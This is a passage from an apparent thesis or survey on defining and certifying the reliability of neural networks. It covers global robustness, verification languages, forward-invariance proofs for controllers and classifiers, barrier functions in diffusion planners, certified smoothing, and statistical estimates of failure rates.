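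Taken literally, global robustness is impossible for a classifier that uses more than one label. Suppose a network labels one picture "frog" and another "lorry". We can fade the frog into the lorry by changing each brightness value in a straight line. No two CIFAR-10 pictures are more than √3072, or 55.4, apart, so if each step can be as large as ε = 0.5, the fade needs at most 111 steps. Global robustness requires each picture in the sequence to have the same label as the one before it, so the lorry would also have to be labelled "frog". Since the network labels it "lorry", the label must change at some step, and the pictures on either side of that step violate the requirement.

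A smaller ε only makes the sequence longer. The argument works whenever the input space is connected, meaning that a sequence of small steps can link any two inputs. It doesn't work for inputs such as yes-or-no answers. Local robustness avoids the problem because it applies only around chosen photographs, so the decision boundary can run through the half-faded pictures between them.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, repair the definition by allowing the label to change where the network's confidence is low. A classifier's last step usually converts its scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the largest of these is the confidence. Their version is

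for every x and x′: if x and x′ are close and conf(f(x)) > κ, then f(x) and f(x′) are the same label,

where κ is a threshold. With two labels, the confidence at the decision boundary is exactly 0.5, because the two scores are equal there. If κ is 0.75, the network passes as long as its confidence is no higher than 0.75 at any input close to the boundary. In effect, the repaired definition limits how steeply the confidence may rise.

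Athavale and colleagues check this by putting two copies of the network side by side and treating them as one network with twice as many inputs. This technique, self-composition, turns a statement about two runs into an ordinary requirement with one P and one Q. They tested four networks with up to 50 units each. For one that sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness at thresholds above 0.75. The other three passed at thresholds above 0.5.

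The same method can check fairness, for instance by requiring the same label for two people who differ in ethnicity but are otherwise nearly alike. Athavale and colleagues tested a network trained on records of criminal defendants and found a counterexample at a threshold of 0.99. They proved that the network met the requirement at 0.999, which took almost three hours of computing.

A proof at such a high threshold may apply to very few people. A network can also pass without becoming more stable. Dividing all its scores by a large enough constant leaves every label unchanged but lowers the confidence below κ for every input, so the requirement no longer applies to any of them. The repaired definition is therefore informative only if the tester also reports how often the network's confidence exceeds κ. The method is also better suited to networks with few labels, because it approximates the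 confidence. At the setting Athavale and colleagues used, the approximation can be wrong by 0.01 for two labels but by 0.51 for ten, which makes it hard to prove the requirement for a CIFAR-10 network.

Boetius and Leue describe two other repairs. One adds a "not robust here" label that the classifier can use along the boundaries. The other limits how much the scores may change between nearby inputs instead of requiring those inputs to get the same label. The fading argument doesn't rule out this second repair, because small changes can add up over 111 steps.

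*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the limit on changes and describes it as particularly relevant to controllers. Its example is adaptive cruise control, which should not respond very differently to two similar traffic situations. But a controller that always sends the same command would satisfy this requirement even if that command were unsafe, so the requirement can't replace a safe set.

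### What the specification language can now express

In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues listed four faults in VNN-LIB. It could refer to only one network at a time, which excluded hyperproperties unless users had special tools. Its specifications were very long. It had no formal definition of its grammar or meaning, and it could not refer to a dataset.

Version 2.0, which Daggitt (2025) announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* that December, corrects two of these faults. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give the language a precise grammar and meaning, which they checked with a proof assistant. A specification can now refer to several networks and declare one equal to another, so users can write global robustness directly. Previously, they had to merge two copies of the network into one file, so the file they verified wasn't the one they deployed. Every task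 in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version in the new format, and the competing programs could handle most of them.

The other two faults remain. Each input number still needs its own bounds, so local robustness around one CIFAR-10 picture takes 6,144 inequalities. The grammar also has no way to refer to a dataset. Some higher-level languages fill part of this gap. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) presents CAISAR, a program that lets a user write one requirement covering every image in a dataset and translates it for existing verifiers. Since 2025 the standard format has been able to express two-run requirements, but it still cannot express the period that a controller needs or the probability that a generative model needs.

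### Variety

Users usually want varied outputs from a generative model. No requirement on single outputs can express this, however strict Q is, because a model that always returns the same correct sonnet would still pass.

Variety is a property of the whole distribution of outputs, and comparing two runs captures only a little of it. For example, if a chemist requires that two independent seeds produce different molecules with a probability of at least 0.9, a model that chooses evenly among just ten molecules meets the requirement. To rule out such a model, the chemist would have to compare more runs or measure the distribution itself.

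### Requirements that nobody can write down

The frog example relied on a person who had labelled the photograph. Users want the right answer for every picture of a frog, but P(x) can't be "x shows a frog", because nobody can define that in terms of pixels. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiaowei Huang (not the author of the Caltech thesis), Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) point out that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, because the right answer is the label a person would give. They ask the user to supply a region around each image in which the label is beyond dispute, and then verify that the network's answer doesn't change there. Alberti and colleagues similarly explain that the field focuses on local robustness because it remains well defined for images and text even when fully describing the right answer is impractical or impossible.

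This substitute covers very little of the input space. If each input value can change by at most 8/255 of its range in either direction, it can vary over at most 16/255 of that range. The regions around all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images therefore fill less than one part in 10³⁶⁸⁹ of the space. Most of the rest looks like static, so this figure doesn't measure how many realistic pictures the regions miss.

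Nobody can calculate that number, because the set of realistic pictures has no mathematical definition either. Cordeiro and colleagues call the inputs that a network will encounter the data manifold, and they see no reason to require any particular behaviour outside it. In practice, engineers approximate the manifold with small regions around the training examples.

P can also be too wide. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that a program stores as 1 or 0. Listing the permitted values separately makes verification slow, so engineers usually allow every value from 0 to 1. A verifier may then reject a network because of its output for 0.97, which no user can enter.

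Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a generative model as a stand-in for the realistic pictures. For each label c, they train a model G_c that turns a random seed z into a picture, and they require of the classifier f that

Pr( f(G_c(z′)) = c for every z′ within ε of z ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This combines an average-case requirement on the seeds with a worst-case requirement around each seed. Checking it in full would have taken tens of thousands of local robustness proofs for each classifier, so the comparison measured only how often f(G_c(z)) = c. Three classifiers of handwritten digits were all about 99.8% accurate on the usual test set. They scored 98.9% to 99.4% on pictures from one set of generative models, and 92.8% to 93.8% on pictures from a second set of models whose training data also included rotated, sheared and shifted digits.

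The scores depend on the generative models, which Fijalkow and Gupta assume produce a wide variety of pictures, almost all of them realistic. These assumptions are breadth and validity again, and validity holds only roughly. When five people examined 100 of the generated digits, four were either rubbish or misidentified, so a classifier as good as those people would score about 96%. A tester therefore needs a reliable generative model to define a classifier's reliability this way.

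### Robust to what?

Philosophers have tried to find the common structure in a different way. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, start from the observation that machine learning researchers use "robustness" for many things, often without defining it. They define it as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. The domain is the set of changes to consider, and the tolerance is how much the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

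d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α, for every m in the domain.

Here do(M = m) means setting the modifier to m, d measures the resulting change in the target, and α is the tolerance. For a network that detects COVID-19 in X-ray images, the target could be its accuracy, the modifier the type of X-ray machine, the domain the machines used at a group of hospitals, and the tolerance two percentage points. Accuracy is an average over patients, so the definition can express average-case requirements even though it covers every m in the domain.

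Freiesleben and Grote consider three explanations for the fragmented state of robustness research:

- Researchers have different purposes. Adversarial attacks matter for a self-driving car but not for an epidemiologist who estimates the spread of a virus.
- "Robustness" is a vague umbrella term for phenomena with no common structure.
- Robustness reduces to some better-defined concept, such as generalisation, extrapolation or uncertainty.

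They accept the explanation from different purposes and reject the other two. Against the umbrella explanation, they offer their own definition, which covers many kinds of robustness. Against reduction, they argue that ordinary generalisation concerns new data of the same kind as the training data, whereas robustness concerns what happens when conditions change. Extrapolation assumes that the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same, but it can change too. For example, a dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 but less so in 2022. Uncertainty estimates give little weight to unlikely conditions, but a single unlikely condition in the domain is enough to break robustness.

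The definition works well for a classifier under noise. The target is the label, the modifier is the set of brightness values, the domain is every change up to ε, and the tolerance is zero. But like plain local robustness, the definition doesn't require the label to be correct. Freiesleben and Grote address this by treating good performance under ordinary conditions as a precondition for any useful analysis of robustness.

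The controller fits less well, because robustness compares the system with its own undisturbed behaviour, whereas safety requires it to stay in the safe set. A Segway lying on its side is robust to gusts because they don't move it, but it is outside the safe set. In the balancing example with k = 2, a disturbance of up to 0.5 moves the tilt at most 0.5 from its undisturbed course. This robustness result implies safety only if the undisturbed course stays at least 0.5 inside the safe set.

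Rule compliance is a different property from robustness. When a model composes a piece with the requested 40 notes, nobody has perturbed anything, and there is no original piece to compare it with. If we treat the random seed as the modifier and compliance as the target, a model that always breaks the rule is as robust as one that always obeys it. A generative model can be robust in other ways, for example if its compliance rate stays the same when a user rewords the prompt, but Huang's definition doesn't require that.

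Freiesleben and Grote's argument against the umbrella explanation is convincing for robustness but doesn't apply to reliability. Their definition describes how much something may change. Huang's definitions also require the answer to be right, the state to be safe or the output to obey the rule. The P-and-Q template can express these requirements because Q is an absolute condition.

### Does a template that fits everything define anything?

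A critic could object that the template is too permissive. Because engineers can move the dynamics, a judge or a second copy of the network into f, they can make almost any wish fit. For example, "For every request, if it is legal, then the output satisfies the user" fits the template, but an engineer can't check it. Freiesleben and Grote's definition faces the same objection, because almost anything in the development and use of a network can be the target or modifier, and the domain and the tolerance are left to the user.

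The objection is right that the form alone doesn't explain what makes a neural network reliable. But Freiesleben and Grote offer their definition as a common language, in which a complete claim about robustness specifies the target, the modifier, the domain and the tolerance. Such a language is useful even if it rules nothing out, because it makes vague claims comparable. For example, specifying the domain shows that the proof by Wei and colleagues that a drone is robust to wind allows for almost no wind, and that the million simulated flights by Li and colleagues included none. Without that information, the drone with the proof sounds safer than the one that has only passed simulations.

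The two templates also define what has to be true without specifying how anyone knows it, so they don't distinguish robust accuracy measured by attacks from robust accuracy proved by certificates.

Comparisons are most useful within one setting, where the entries have the same units. Two classifiers with the same ε and the same test images can be ranked. But the domain is a distance between brightness values for a classifier, a force in newtons for a robot arm, and a set of random seeds for a piano model. These can't be converted to a common unit, so the completed templates can show that the three systems have different requirements but not which is most reliable.

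## Can one mathematical method deliver all three?

Different requirements can still be proved by the same method. Certificates for classifiers and controllers both use Lipschitz constants. Brau and colleagues recount that Rudolf Lipschitz used his condition to determine when a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x), has exactly one solution. Huang's thesis proposes a broader connection by treating every network's computation as a path through a space of states, so that making a network reliable means shaping its path.

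### A computation as a path

In a residual network, a common design for image classifiers, each layer adds a correction to the hidden state instead of replacing it:

ηₙ = ηₙ₋₁ + f(ηₙ₋₁, θₙ).

The state therefore moves in discrete steps, one per layer. A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) moves continuously. Its network computes a velocity,

dη/dt = f(η, t, θ),

and a numerical solver follows the motion until a chosen time T, when the state becomes the output. A diffusion model adds randomness:

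dη = f(η, t, θ) dt + g(t) dw,

where dw is a tiny random push and g(t) sets its strength.

Huang points out that a residual network can be seen as a neural ODE solved in coarse steps. A guarantee that holds for the continuous motion may fail for these steps. Suppose f(η) = −3η. In the neural ODE, η shrinks towards zero, so a state between −1 and 1 stays in that range. In the residual network with the same f, each layer computes η + f(η) = −2η, which doubles the distance from zero.

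The thesis doesn't use a single method for all its networks. It uses forward invariance for neural ODEs, Stochastic Control Guidance for diffusion models, and, for ordinary classifiers, Lipschitz bounds and a feedback loop that lets the network revise its answer. FI-ODE is the best case for a shared method because it applies forward invariance to both control and classification.

### One condition for a Segway and a photograph

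FI-ODE describes each problem with a moving state η and an input x that influences the motion and may be slightly wrong.

| | Segway | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| State η | Tilt, speed and rate of tilting | One score per label, adding up to 1 |
| Input x | The machine's 11 physical constants | The image |
| Starting state | Anywhere in the set | All scores equal |
| V | ηᵀPη | 1 − (score of the true label − best other score) |
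| Set to stay in | V ≤ 0.15 | V ≤ 1 |

For the Segway, the neural ODE combines the physical equations with the network that controls the motors. V is a weighted sum of the squares and pairwise products of the three state variables, with the weights given by the matrix P. The states with V ≤ 0.15 form an ellipsoid around the upright position.

In the classifier, the scores change over time while the image that drives them stays fixed, and the label with the highest score at time T is the answer. If a picture of a frog has a score of 0.6 for "frog" and 0.3 for "lorry", V is 1 − (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.7. If the picture shows a lorry, the same scores give V = 1 − (0.3 − 0.6) = 1.3. The set V ≤ 1 contains the states in which no label scores higher than the true one, and its edge, V = 1, is the decision boundary.

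The starting state lies on this boundary because all its scores are equal. If V decreases at every point on the boundary, the scores immediately move into the true label's region and cannot leave it.

To allow for errors in x of size up to ε, Huang and colleagues require that at every state on the boundary

rate of change of V ≤ −ε · L_V · L_f.

L_f limits how much the velocity changes when x changes, and L_V limits how much V changes when the state changes. An error of size ε in x can therefore raise V's rate of change by at most ε · L_V · L_f. If V falls at least this fast for the original x, V can't rise for any x within ε of the original. In the classifier, L_V is √2 and the orthogonal layers make L_f equal to 1, so for ε = 0.141, V has to fall at a rate of at least 0.2.

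L_f is hard to calculate for the Segway because the velocity includes the physical equations, so Huang and colleagues check directly that V falls for every combination of constants within 2% of their assumed values.

### Covering the boundary with points

The training program picks states, calculates how V is changing at each one, and adjusts the network wherever V doesn't fall fast enough. As training goes on, the program concentrates on the states that matter for the proof. For the Segway, these are near the boundary, which moves because the program also adjusts P. The program also searches for the states and physical constants that come closest to violating the condition, and trains the network on them.

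The proof has to cover every point on the boundary, not only the samples. Huang and colleagues lay a grid of points over the boundary, close enough together that small neighbourhoods around the points cover all of it. They then use CROWN, a verification program, to calculate a guaranteed limit on V's rate of change in each neighbourhood. If the condition holds in every neighbourhood, it holds on the whole boundary.

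The Segway's proof took 3 seconds with exact constants, but 55 minutes when it allowed for the 2% errors in them, because the grid then had to cover the constants as well as the states.

The classifier needs far more points because its state has ten numbers instead of three. At a spacing of 1/40, one label's boundary takes 41 million points. A spacing of 1/20 takes only 367,000, but the neighbourhoods are so large that a quick Lipschitz calculation certified no CIFAR-10 images. The same calculation certified 27.4% at 1/30 and 33.5% at 1/40, and CROWN's tighter limits raised this to 42.3%. With 100 labels, a spacing of 1/40 would take about 10³³ points per label, so certifying a classifier this way is practical only for a few labels.

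### The Segway results

Huang and colleagues tested each controller from 1,000 starting states inside the set. They used projected gradient descent to choose the states and the errors in the constants to try to make the machine leave the set. The table shows how many runs stayed inside.

| Controller | Correct constants | Constants wrong by up to 2% | Proof of invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust linear controller | 96.2% | 92.8% | None |
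| Robust MBP, an earlier neural method | 94.3% | 93.6% | None |
| Ordinary training | 58.0% | 50.4% | None |
| Basic Lyapunov training | 90.2% | 52.6% | None |
| Lyapunov training, focused sampling | 100% | 68.9% | Correct constants only |
| Lyapunov training, adversarial examples | 100% | 97.8% | Correct constants only |
| Lyapunov training with both (FI-ODE) | 100% | 100% | All errors up to 2% |

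The controller with focused sampling has a valid proof for the correct constants, yet it left the set in 31% of runs when the constants were slightly wrong. FI-ODE's proof rules this out for constants within the 2% range. Because the condition is checked separately at each state, the proof also holds if the constants drift within that range during a ride. It covers errors in measuring the machine, but not a gust of wind, which would add a force to the equations.

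The percentages aren't failure rates for ordinary use, since the starting states came from an attack. Leaving the set also doesn't necessarily mean falling over. Because training determines P, it also affects which states are in the set, so an engineer still has to check that all of them are acceptable.

Huang and colleagues believed this was the first useful proof of its kind for a neural ODE controller. Researchers have since certified controllers for larger systems, such as the eight-dimensional robot arm of Wei and colleagues.

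### The image results

For images, Huang and colleagues compared FI-ODE with other neural ODEs and with closely related MonDeq networks. MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits.

| Images | Perturbation length | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Lipschitz-MonDeq | 95.60% | 94.42% | 83.09% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Semi-MonDeq (100 images only) | 99% | 99% | 99% |
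| MNIST | 0.1 | FI-ODE | 99.35% | 99.09% | 95.75% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | Lipschitz-MonDeq | 95.60% | 93.09% | 50.56% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | FI-ODE | 99.35% | 98.83% | 81.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | Lipschitz-MonDeq | 66.66% | 50.51% | Below 7.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | Neural ODE without Lyapunov training | 69.05% | 56.94% | 16.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | FI-ODE without focused sampling | 73.15% | 64.87% | 41.43% |
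| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | FI-ODE without a Lipschitz limit | 82.83% | 74.81% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | FI-ODE | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

FI-ODE has the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Semi-MonDeq may be better, but its certificates take so much computation that the comparison covers only 100 images. The version without a Lipschitz limit withstood attacks best on CIFAR-10 but had no certified images. Brau and colleagues describe robustness and certifiability as logically independent, and this network is a good example of robustness without certifiability.

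FI-ODE certifies far fewer images than networks outside this family. For perturbations of the same length, Hu and colleagues certify 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images, and 81.7% with extra training images from a diffusion model. An older network in their comparison uses the same kind of orthogonal layers as FI-ODE. Its clean accuracy of 74.6% is lower than FI-ODE's, but it certifies 61.4% of images, and its certificate takes a single run instead of checks at 41 million boundary points.

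Part of the gap is probably because FI-ODE proves more than a classifier needs. A controller has to handle every state on the boundary, since a disturbance could push the machine to any of them. A classifier always starts with equal scores, and only the image changes them, so the scores follow one path for each image. FI-ODE still requires V to fall at every boundary state, including an even split between "frog" and "lorry" that a clear picture of a frog may never produce.

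### Barrier functions inside diffusion planners

FI-ODE doesn't cover generation, but other researchers have used barrier functions to connect generation with control. A diffusion planner starts with noise and generates a complete route for a robot or car. The machine carries out the first step, and the planner generates another route from the new position. The route should obey a rule, such as avoiding obstacles, and the machine should stay in its safe set.

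*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) emphasises that such a planner has two kinds of time. Diffusion time counts the denoising steps, and planning time runs along the route. It applies the barrier condition in diffusion time. After each denoising step, including its random noise, a program finds the smallest correction that makes the draft satisfy the condition.

The initial draft is pure noise and almost certainly runs through obstacles, so ordinary forward invariance would not help. Xiao and colleagues instead prove that, with probability close to one, the draft enters the permitted set before denoising ends and then stays there.

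This can trap a route on the wrong side of an obstacle. Once a point on the draft route is on one side, the barrier keeps it from crossing to the other, even if the only sensible route runs there. Two variants of the method loosen the rule at first and tighten it as denoising proceeds.

Ku and Lyu (2026) object in *PC-Diffuser* that invariance in diffusion time certifies the successive versions of the route produced during denoising, not the path the car will drive. A planned route can avoid every obstacle but include a turn that the car can't make. Their method therefore applies the barrier in planning time. At each denoising step, it predicts the finished route, simulates a car following it, and adjusts the speed where necessary without changing the steering. It then adds noise to the corrected route and continues denoising.

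Ku and Lyu tested their method on 68 simulated traffic scenarios in which the original planner always crashed. Their method crashed in 10.3% of runs, compared with 79% to 89% for the three versions of SafeDiffuser. The figure rose to 16.9% when the method corrected the route only once, at the end, and to 21.3% without a realistic model of the car's motion. The full method takes five times as long as the original planner and produces only two plans a second.

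Ku and Lyu prove that the safe set is forward invariant, yet some collisions remain. They attribute these to simulated cars that sometimes swarm around the vehicle from all sides. But the proof also has a relevant gap. Its formula for how the distance to another car changes includes only the planner's own motion, and the planner may choose any speed at any moment, so a speed of zero always satisfies the condition. In real traffic, another driver can run into a stationary car, and a car at 100 km/h can't stop at once.

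*Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* makes a similar simplification. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025) requires each state on the route to satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state),

where h is the barrier function, so the safety margin can shrink by at most a fraction α per step. The method assumes that there are no limits on the machine's controls. *D-SafeMPC* (2026) includes the machine's dynamics by moving each draft onto a set of routes that are both safe and physically possible.

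A diffusion planner can meet the definition of reliability for generation but fail the one for control. If the rule covers only the obstacles on the map, every plan could satisfy it and still steer a car into a crash. Applying the barrier to the car's simulated motion brings the two definitions closer, but the result depends on how accurate the model of the car and the traffic is.

### Diffusion models inside certified classifiers

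Other researchers use diffusion models to improve classification. Randomized smoothing needs a classifier that can recognise noisy images, and diffusion models are very good at removing noise. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes a combination of the two called diffusion denoised smoothing. A program rescales each noisy copy of the image to resemble an intermediate image from the diffusion process. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result for the vote.

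The certificate comes from the noise and the vote, so it holds even with a poor denoiser. A better denoiser increases the winning label's share of the vote and therefore the certified radius. But the diffusion model can misestimate how much noise the program added, which gives the classifier images slightly unlike those it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to withstand this error and reports higher certified accuracy than all earlier smoothing methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

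Running a diffusion model on every noisy copy takes a lot of computation. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains a network to give noisy and clean versions of an image consistent internal representations. It reports better results than classical smoothing, with a fraction of the computation that methods using a diffusion model need.

These methods reuse the generative model as a component, and their proofs don't depend on its path. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Huang's view because it certifies the whole denoising process, which starts with pure noise and uses a little information from the input image at each step. The method relies on differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a change in the input can affect the distribution of a random output. Adding up the limits for all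 the steps gives a limit on how much an adversarial change to the image can affect the final label. With one way of guiding the steps, the method improved both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

Here, a proof about a diffusion model's path makes a classifier more reliable. The proof shows that the label is stable, but it has no bearing on whether the same model would follow a composer's rules.

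### A safe set that nobody knows in advance

FI-ODE uses the same inequality for the Segway and the classifier, but only the Segway's V can be calculated while the system is running. An onboard computer can read the tilt and speed, calculate ηᵀPη, and switch to a backup controller if the value gets too close to 0.15. Calculating the classifier's V requires knowing the true label, which is what the classifier has to find.

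Huang and colleagues could calculate V because their test images have labels. When the classifier is in use, an engineer could repeat the check with the label the network chose. At most one label can pass, because "frog" and "lorry" can't both be gaining on every other label at the starting state. But a pass only shows that the answer is stable, so "frog" could pass the check even when the picture shows a lorry.

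The same problem limits barrier functions. A planner can correct a car's speed because it has an estimate of where the other cars are. To steer a classifier's path towards "frog", a program would already need the picture's correct label. FI-ODE uses a barrier in its classifier, but only to keep the scores positive and their sum equal to one, which should be true for every image.

Generation also differs from control in that only the final state of a diffusion model's path matters. A half-finished piece of music can have too many notes as long as the finished piece doesn't, but a Segway has to stay upright throughout. Forcing the intermediate states to obey the rule can even do harm, as happened with the trapped routes.

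Many rules also have no useful V, because a count such as note density has no gradient to follow. If the rule is soft, there is no set to stay in, and a method that always met the target exactly would sample from the wrong distribution. For music, the thesis therefore uses a different part of control theory, which looks for the steering with the lowest expected cost and does not confine the path to a set.

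*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common framework for extending control theory to AI systems in general, but explains why the existing theory can't be applied as it stands. Control engineers use "stability" for the behaviour of a system that changes over time. Most AI systems have been fixed mappings from inputs to outputs, and recent AI research uses the same word for performance that holds up when the data change. Ullrich and colleagues therefore want to define stability and robustness in general terms first, then work out what they mean for each class of system.

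## Can reliability be measured by a single number?

People who have to choose a neural network would like one figure that shows how far they can rely on it. The engineering definition suggests a candidate, the probability that the network fails on a randomly chosen use. To calculate it, an engineer measures the failure rate in each condition and weights it by how often that condition occurs in use (the operational profile):

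failure probability = Σ (frequency of condition i) × (failure rate in condition i).

Suppose that a classifier reads road signs and that its failure rate depends only on the weather. The table compares two towns.

| Weather | Failure rate | Frequency, first town | Contribution | Frequency, second town | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 86% | 0.09% |
| Rain | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 9% | 0.09% |
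| Thick fog | 30% | 1% | 0.30% | 5% | 1.50% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.48% | 100% | 1.68% |

The same network misreads about one sign in 210 in the first town and one in 60 in the second. An opponent who could choose the weather would always choose fog, which would raise the failure rate to 30%. The weighted average therefore describes reliability only when nobody chooses the conditions.

The formula also works for controllers and generative models, but the results come in different units. A classifier that mislabels one image in 10,000 and a controller that fails once in 10,000 hours both have a failure rate of 0.0001. At 30 images a second, the classifier makes a mistake about every six minutes, while the controller runs for over a year between failures. Converting both rates to failures per day would put them in the same units but still count a misread image and a crashed drone as equally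 bad.

### Where the weights and the rates come from

Engineers can sometimes update the weights without new tests. O'Brien and colleagues, who re-weighted their robot's test results in this way, give the example of a car's vision network that was tested in Palo Alto and will operate in Seattle, where weather records supply the new frequencies. The method needs at least one test in every condition, and it assumes that the listed conditions include everything that affects the outcome. They accept that this assumption doesn't hold for images, because many different pictures can show a tree in the rain. If Seattle's rain looks different from Palo Alto's, the network's failure rate in rain may change as well as the frequency of rain.

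*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao et al., 2021) divides the space of inputs into small cells instead of using named conditions. For each cell, it estimates the probability that the next input will fall in it and the probability that the classifier will mislabel a random input from it. It then multiplies the two probabilities and adds the products across all cells. The second probability is probabilistic robustness measured against the true label.

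The method requires each cell to have only one true label. To support this, Zhao and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that pictures with different labels in common image collections differ by much more than the perturbations used in robustness tests. Cells without data have no labels, so the method treats the classifier's majority answer there as the truth, and a classifier that is mostly wrong in those cells would get a good score. The method also assumes that the available data reflect actual use, but developers often collect similar numbers of examples for each label, whatever the real proportions are.

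In Zhao and colleagues' worked example, each input consists of two numbers, and a grid of 250 × 250 cells covers every possible input. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and just cutting each number's range in half would produce about 10⁹²⁵ cells. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to larger problems and tests it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

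Since both factors are estimates, a range may be more honest than a single figure. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, build on the method of *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. If a condition occurred m times in a log of M uses, they put its frequency between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s),

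where a larger s means less trust in a short log. With s = 2 and a log of 100 signs in the first town's proportions, the road-sign classifier's failure probability lies between 0.47% and 1.06%, even if its failure rate in each kind of weather is known exactly. A log of 10,000 signs narrows this to between 0.480% and 0.486%.

Failure rates can be harder to estimate. Tunctürk and colleagues had three language models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs, yet its estimated probability of getting the next ten right ranged from 69% to 99.5%, depending on the calculation's starting assumptions. Ten runs on the same chemical are also weaker evidence than runs on ten different ones. When the researchers counted chemicals instead of runs, the estimated failure probability ranged from 0.4% to 33.5%, which puts the chance of ten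 correct answers in a row between 2% and 96%.

### How much can testing prove?

A system that fails with probability p on each use passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough tests to bring this probability down to 5%, which works out at about

n = 3/p

tests without a single failure. That is 300 tests for a failure rate of 1% and 30,000 for 0.01%. If one test fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p.

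Very low failure rates are impractical to demonstrate by testing alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite the aviation target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To demonstrate this, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure. If the developer retrains the network in the meantime, the earlier flights are evidence about a different network. A mathematical proof can rule out failures that are too rare for testing to find, but only for the equations and perturbations it covers.

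The operational profile can reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the road-sign classifier has improved and now reads 300 signs in fog without a mistake. This shows a failure rate in fog below 1%. Because fog makes up 1% of use in the first town, it then adds at most 0.01% to the total failure rate. A tester who sampled signs at random would need about 30,000 to include 300 in fog.

### Accuracy on familiar data

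Machine learning also has a theory of reliability of its own. Grote, Genin and Sullivan (2024), in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain that statistical learning theory identifies a model's reliability with its accuracy on new examples from the same distribution as its training data. The theory can state how far to trust a test score. If N random test examples played no part in choosing the classifier, Hoeffding's inequality gives

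P( measured accuracy is off by at least t ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nt²).

With 10,000 test images, the probability of an error of two percentage points or more is below 0.07%.

This guarantee no longer applies if developers also use the test images to choose the classifier. If they try a hundred classifiers and keep the one that scores best, they will probably overestimate its accuracy, because its score is partly due to luck. The theory has another guarantee for classifiers chosen and assessed on the same data, but it gets weaker as the classifier becomes able to fit a wider range of patterns. Large neural networks can fit even random noise, so this guarantee is usually too weak to be useful for them, and developers have to rely on test data that they have set aside.

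Grote and colleagues think that accuracy on familiar data is not enough to establish reliability, mainly because conditions change. Sometimes the model's own output changes them, as when an epidemic forecast leads a government to impose a lockdown and the epidemic then takes a different course from the one in the data. A model can also learn a shortcut that works only in the original data. One well-known classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its test score would stay high as long as the wolves in the test pictures also stood in snow.

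An operational profile solves part of this problem. Failures under a condition such as "husky in snow" appear in the weighted sum, but only if an engineer has thought to list that condition.

Another objection to using a single number is that people often make the final decision. A doctor weighs a model's predictions against other evidence and may follow them too often or too rarely, so the model's accuracy doesn't show whether the doctor's decisions improve. Ideally, researchers would test that in a clinical trial.

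People also disagree about whether anyone can judge a network's reliability without understanding how it reaches its answers. Supporters of computational reliabilism argue that a good track record, together with testing and expert oversight, can justify trust in a model that nobody understands. Grote and colleagues object that this assumes settled standards for using such models, which fields like medicine and criminal justice are still working out. Current tools for explaining networks are little help, because they can be wrong and often disagree with one another. Understanding how a network reaches its answers could help an engineer predict its failure rate in new conditions, as it would for the classifier that relied on snow, though it wouldn't change the rate in conditions already tested.

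Even the basic definition of reliability becomes unclear for language models trained on much of the internet. Grote and colleagues ask whether any test data are still new to such a model, and how to estimate its accuracy precisely if its possible uses have no clear limits.

### Twelve metrics and one total

Rabanser and colleagues replace the single failure probability with twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions. They based the dimensions on concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

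| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Types of action | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether cost and time stay steady |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
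| Robustness | Environment | The same when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same when someone rewords the instructions |
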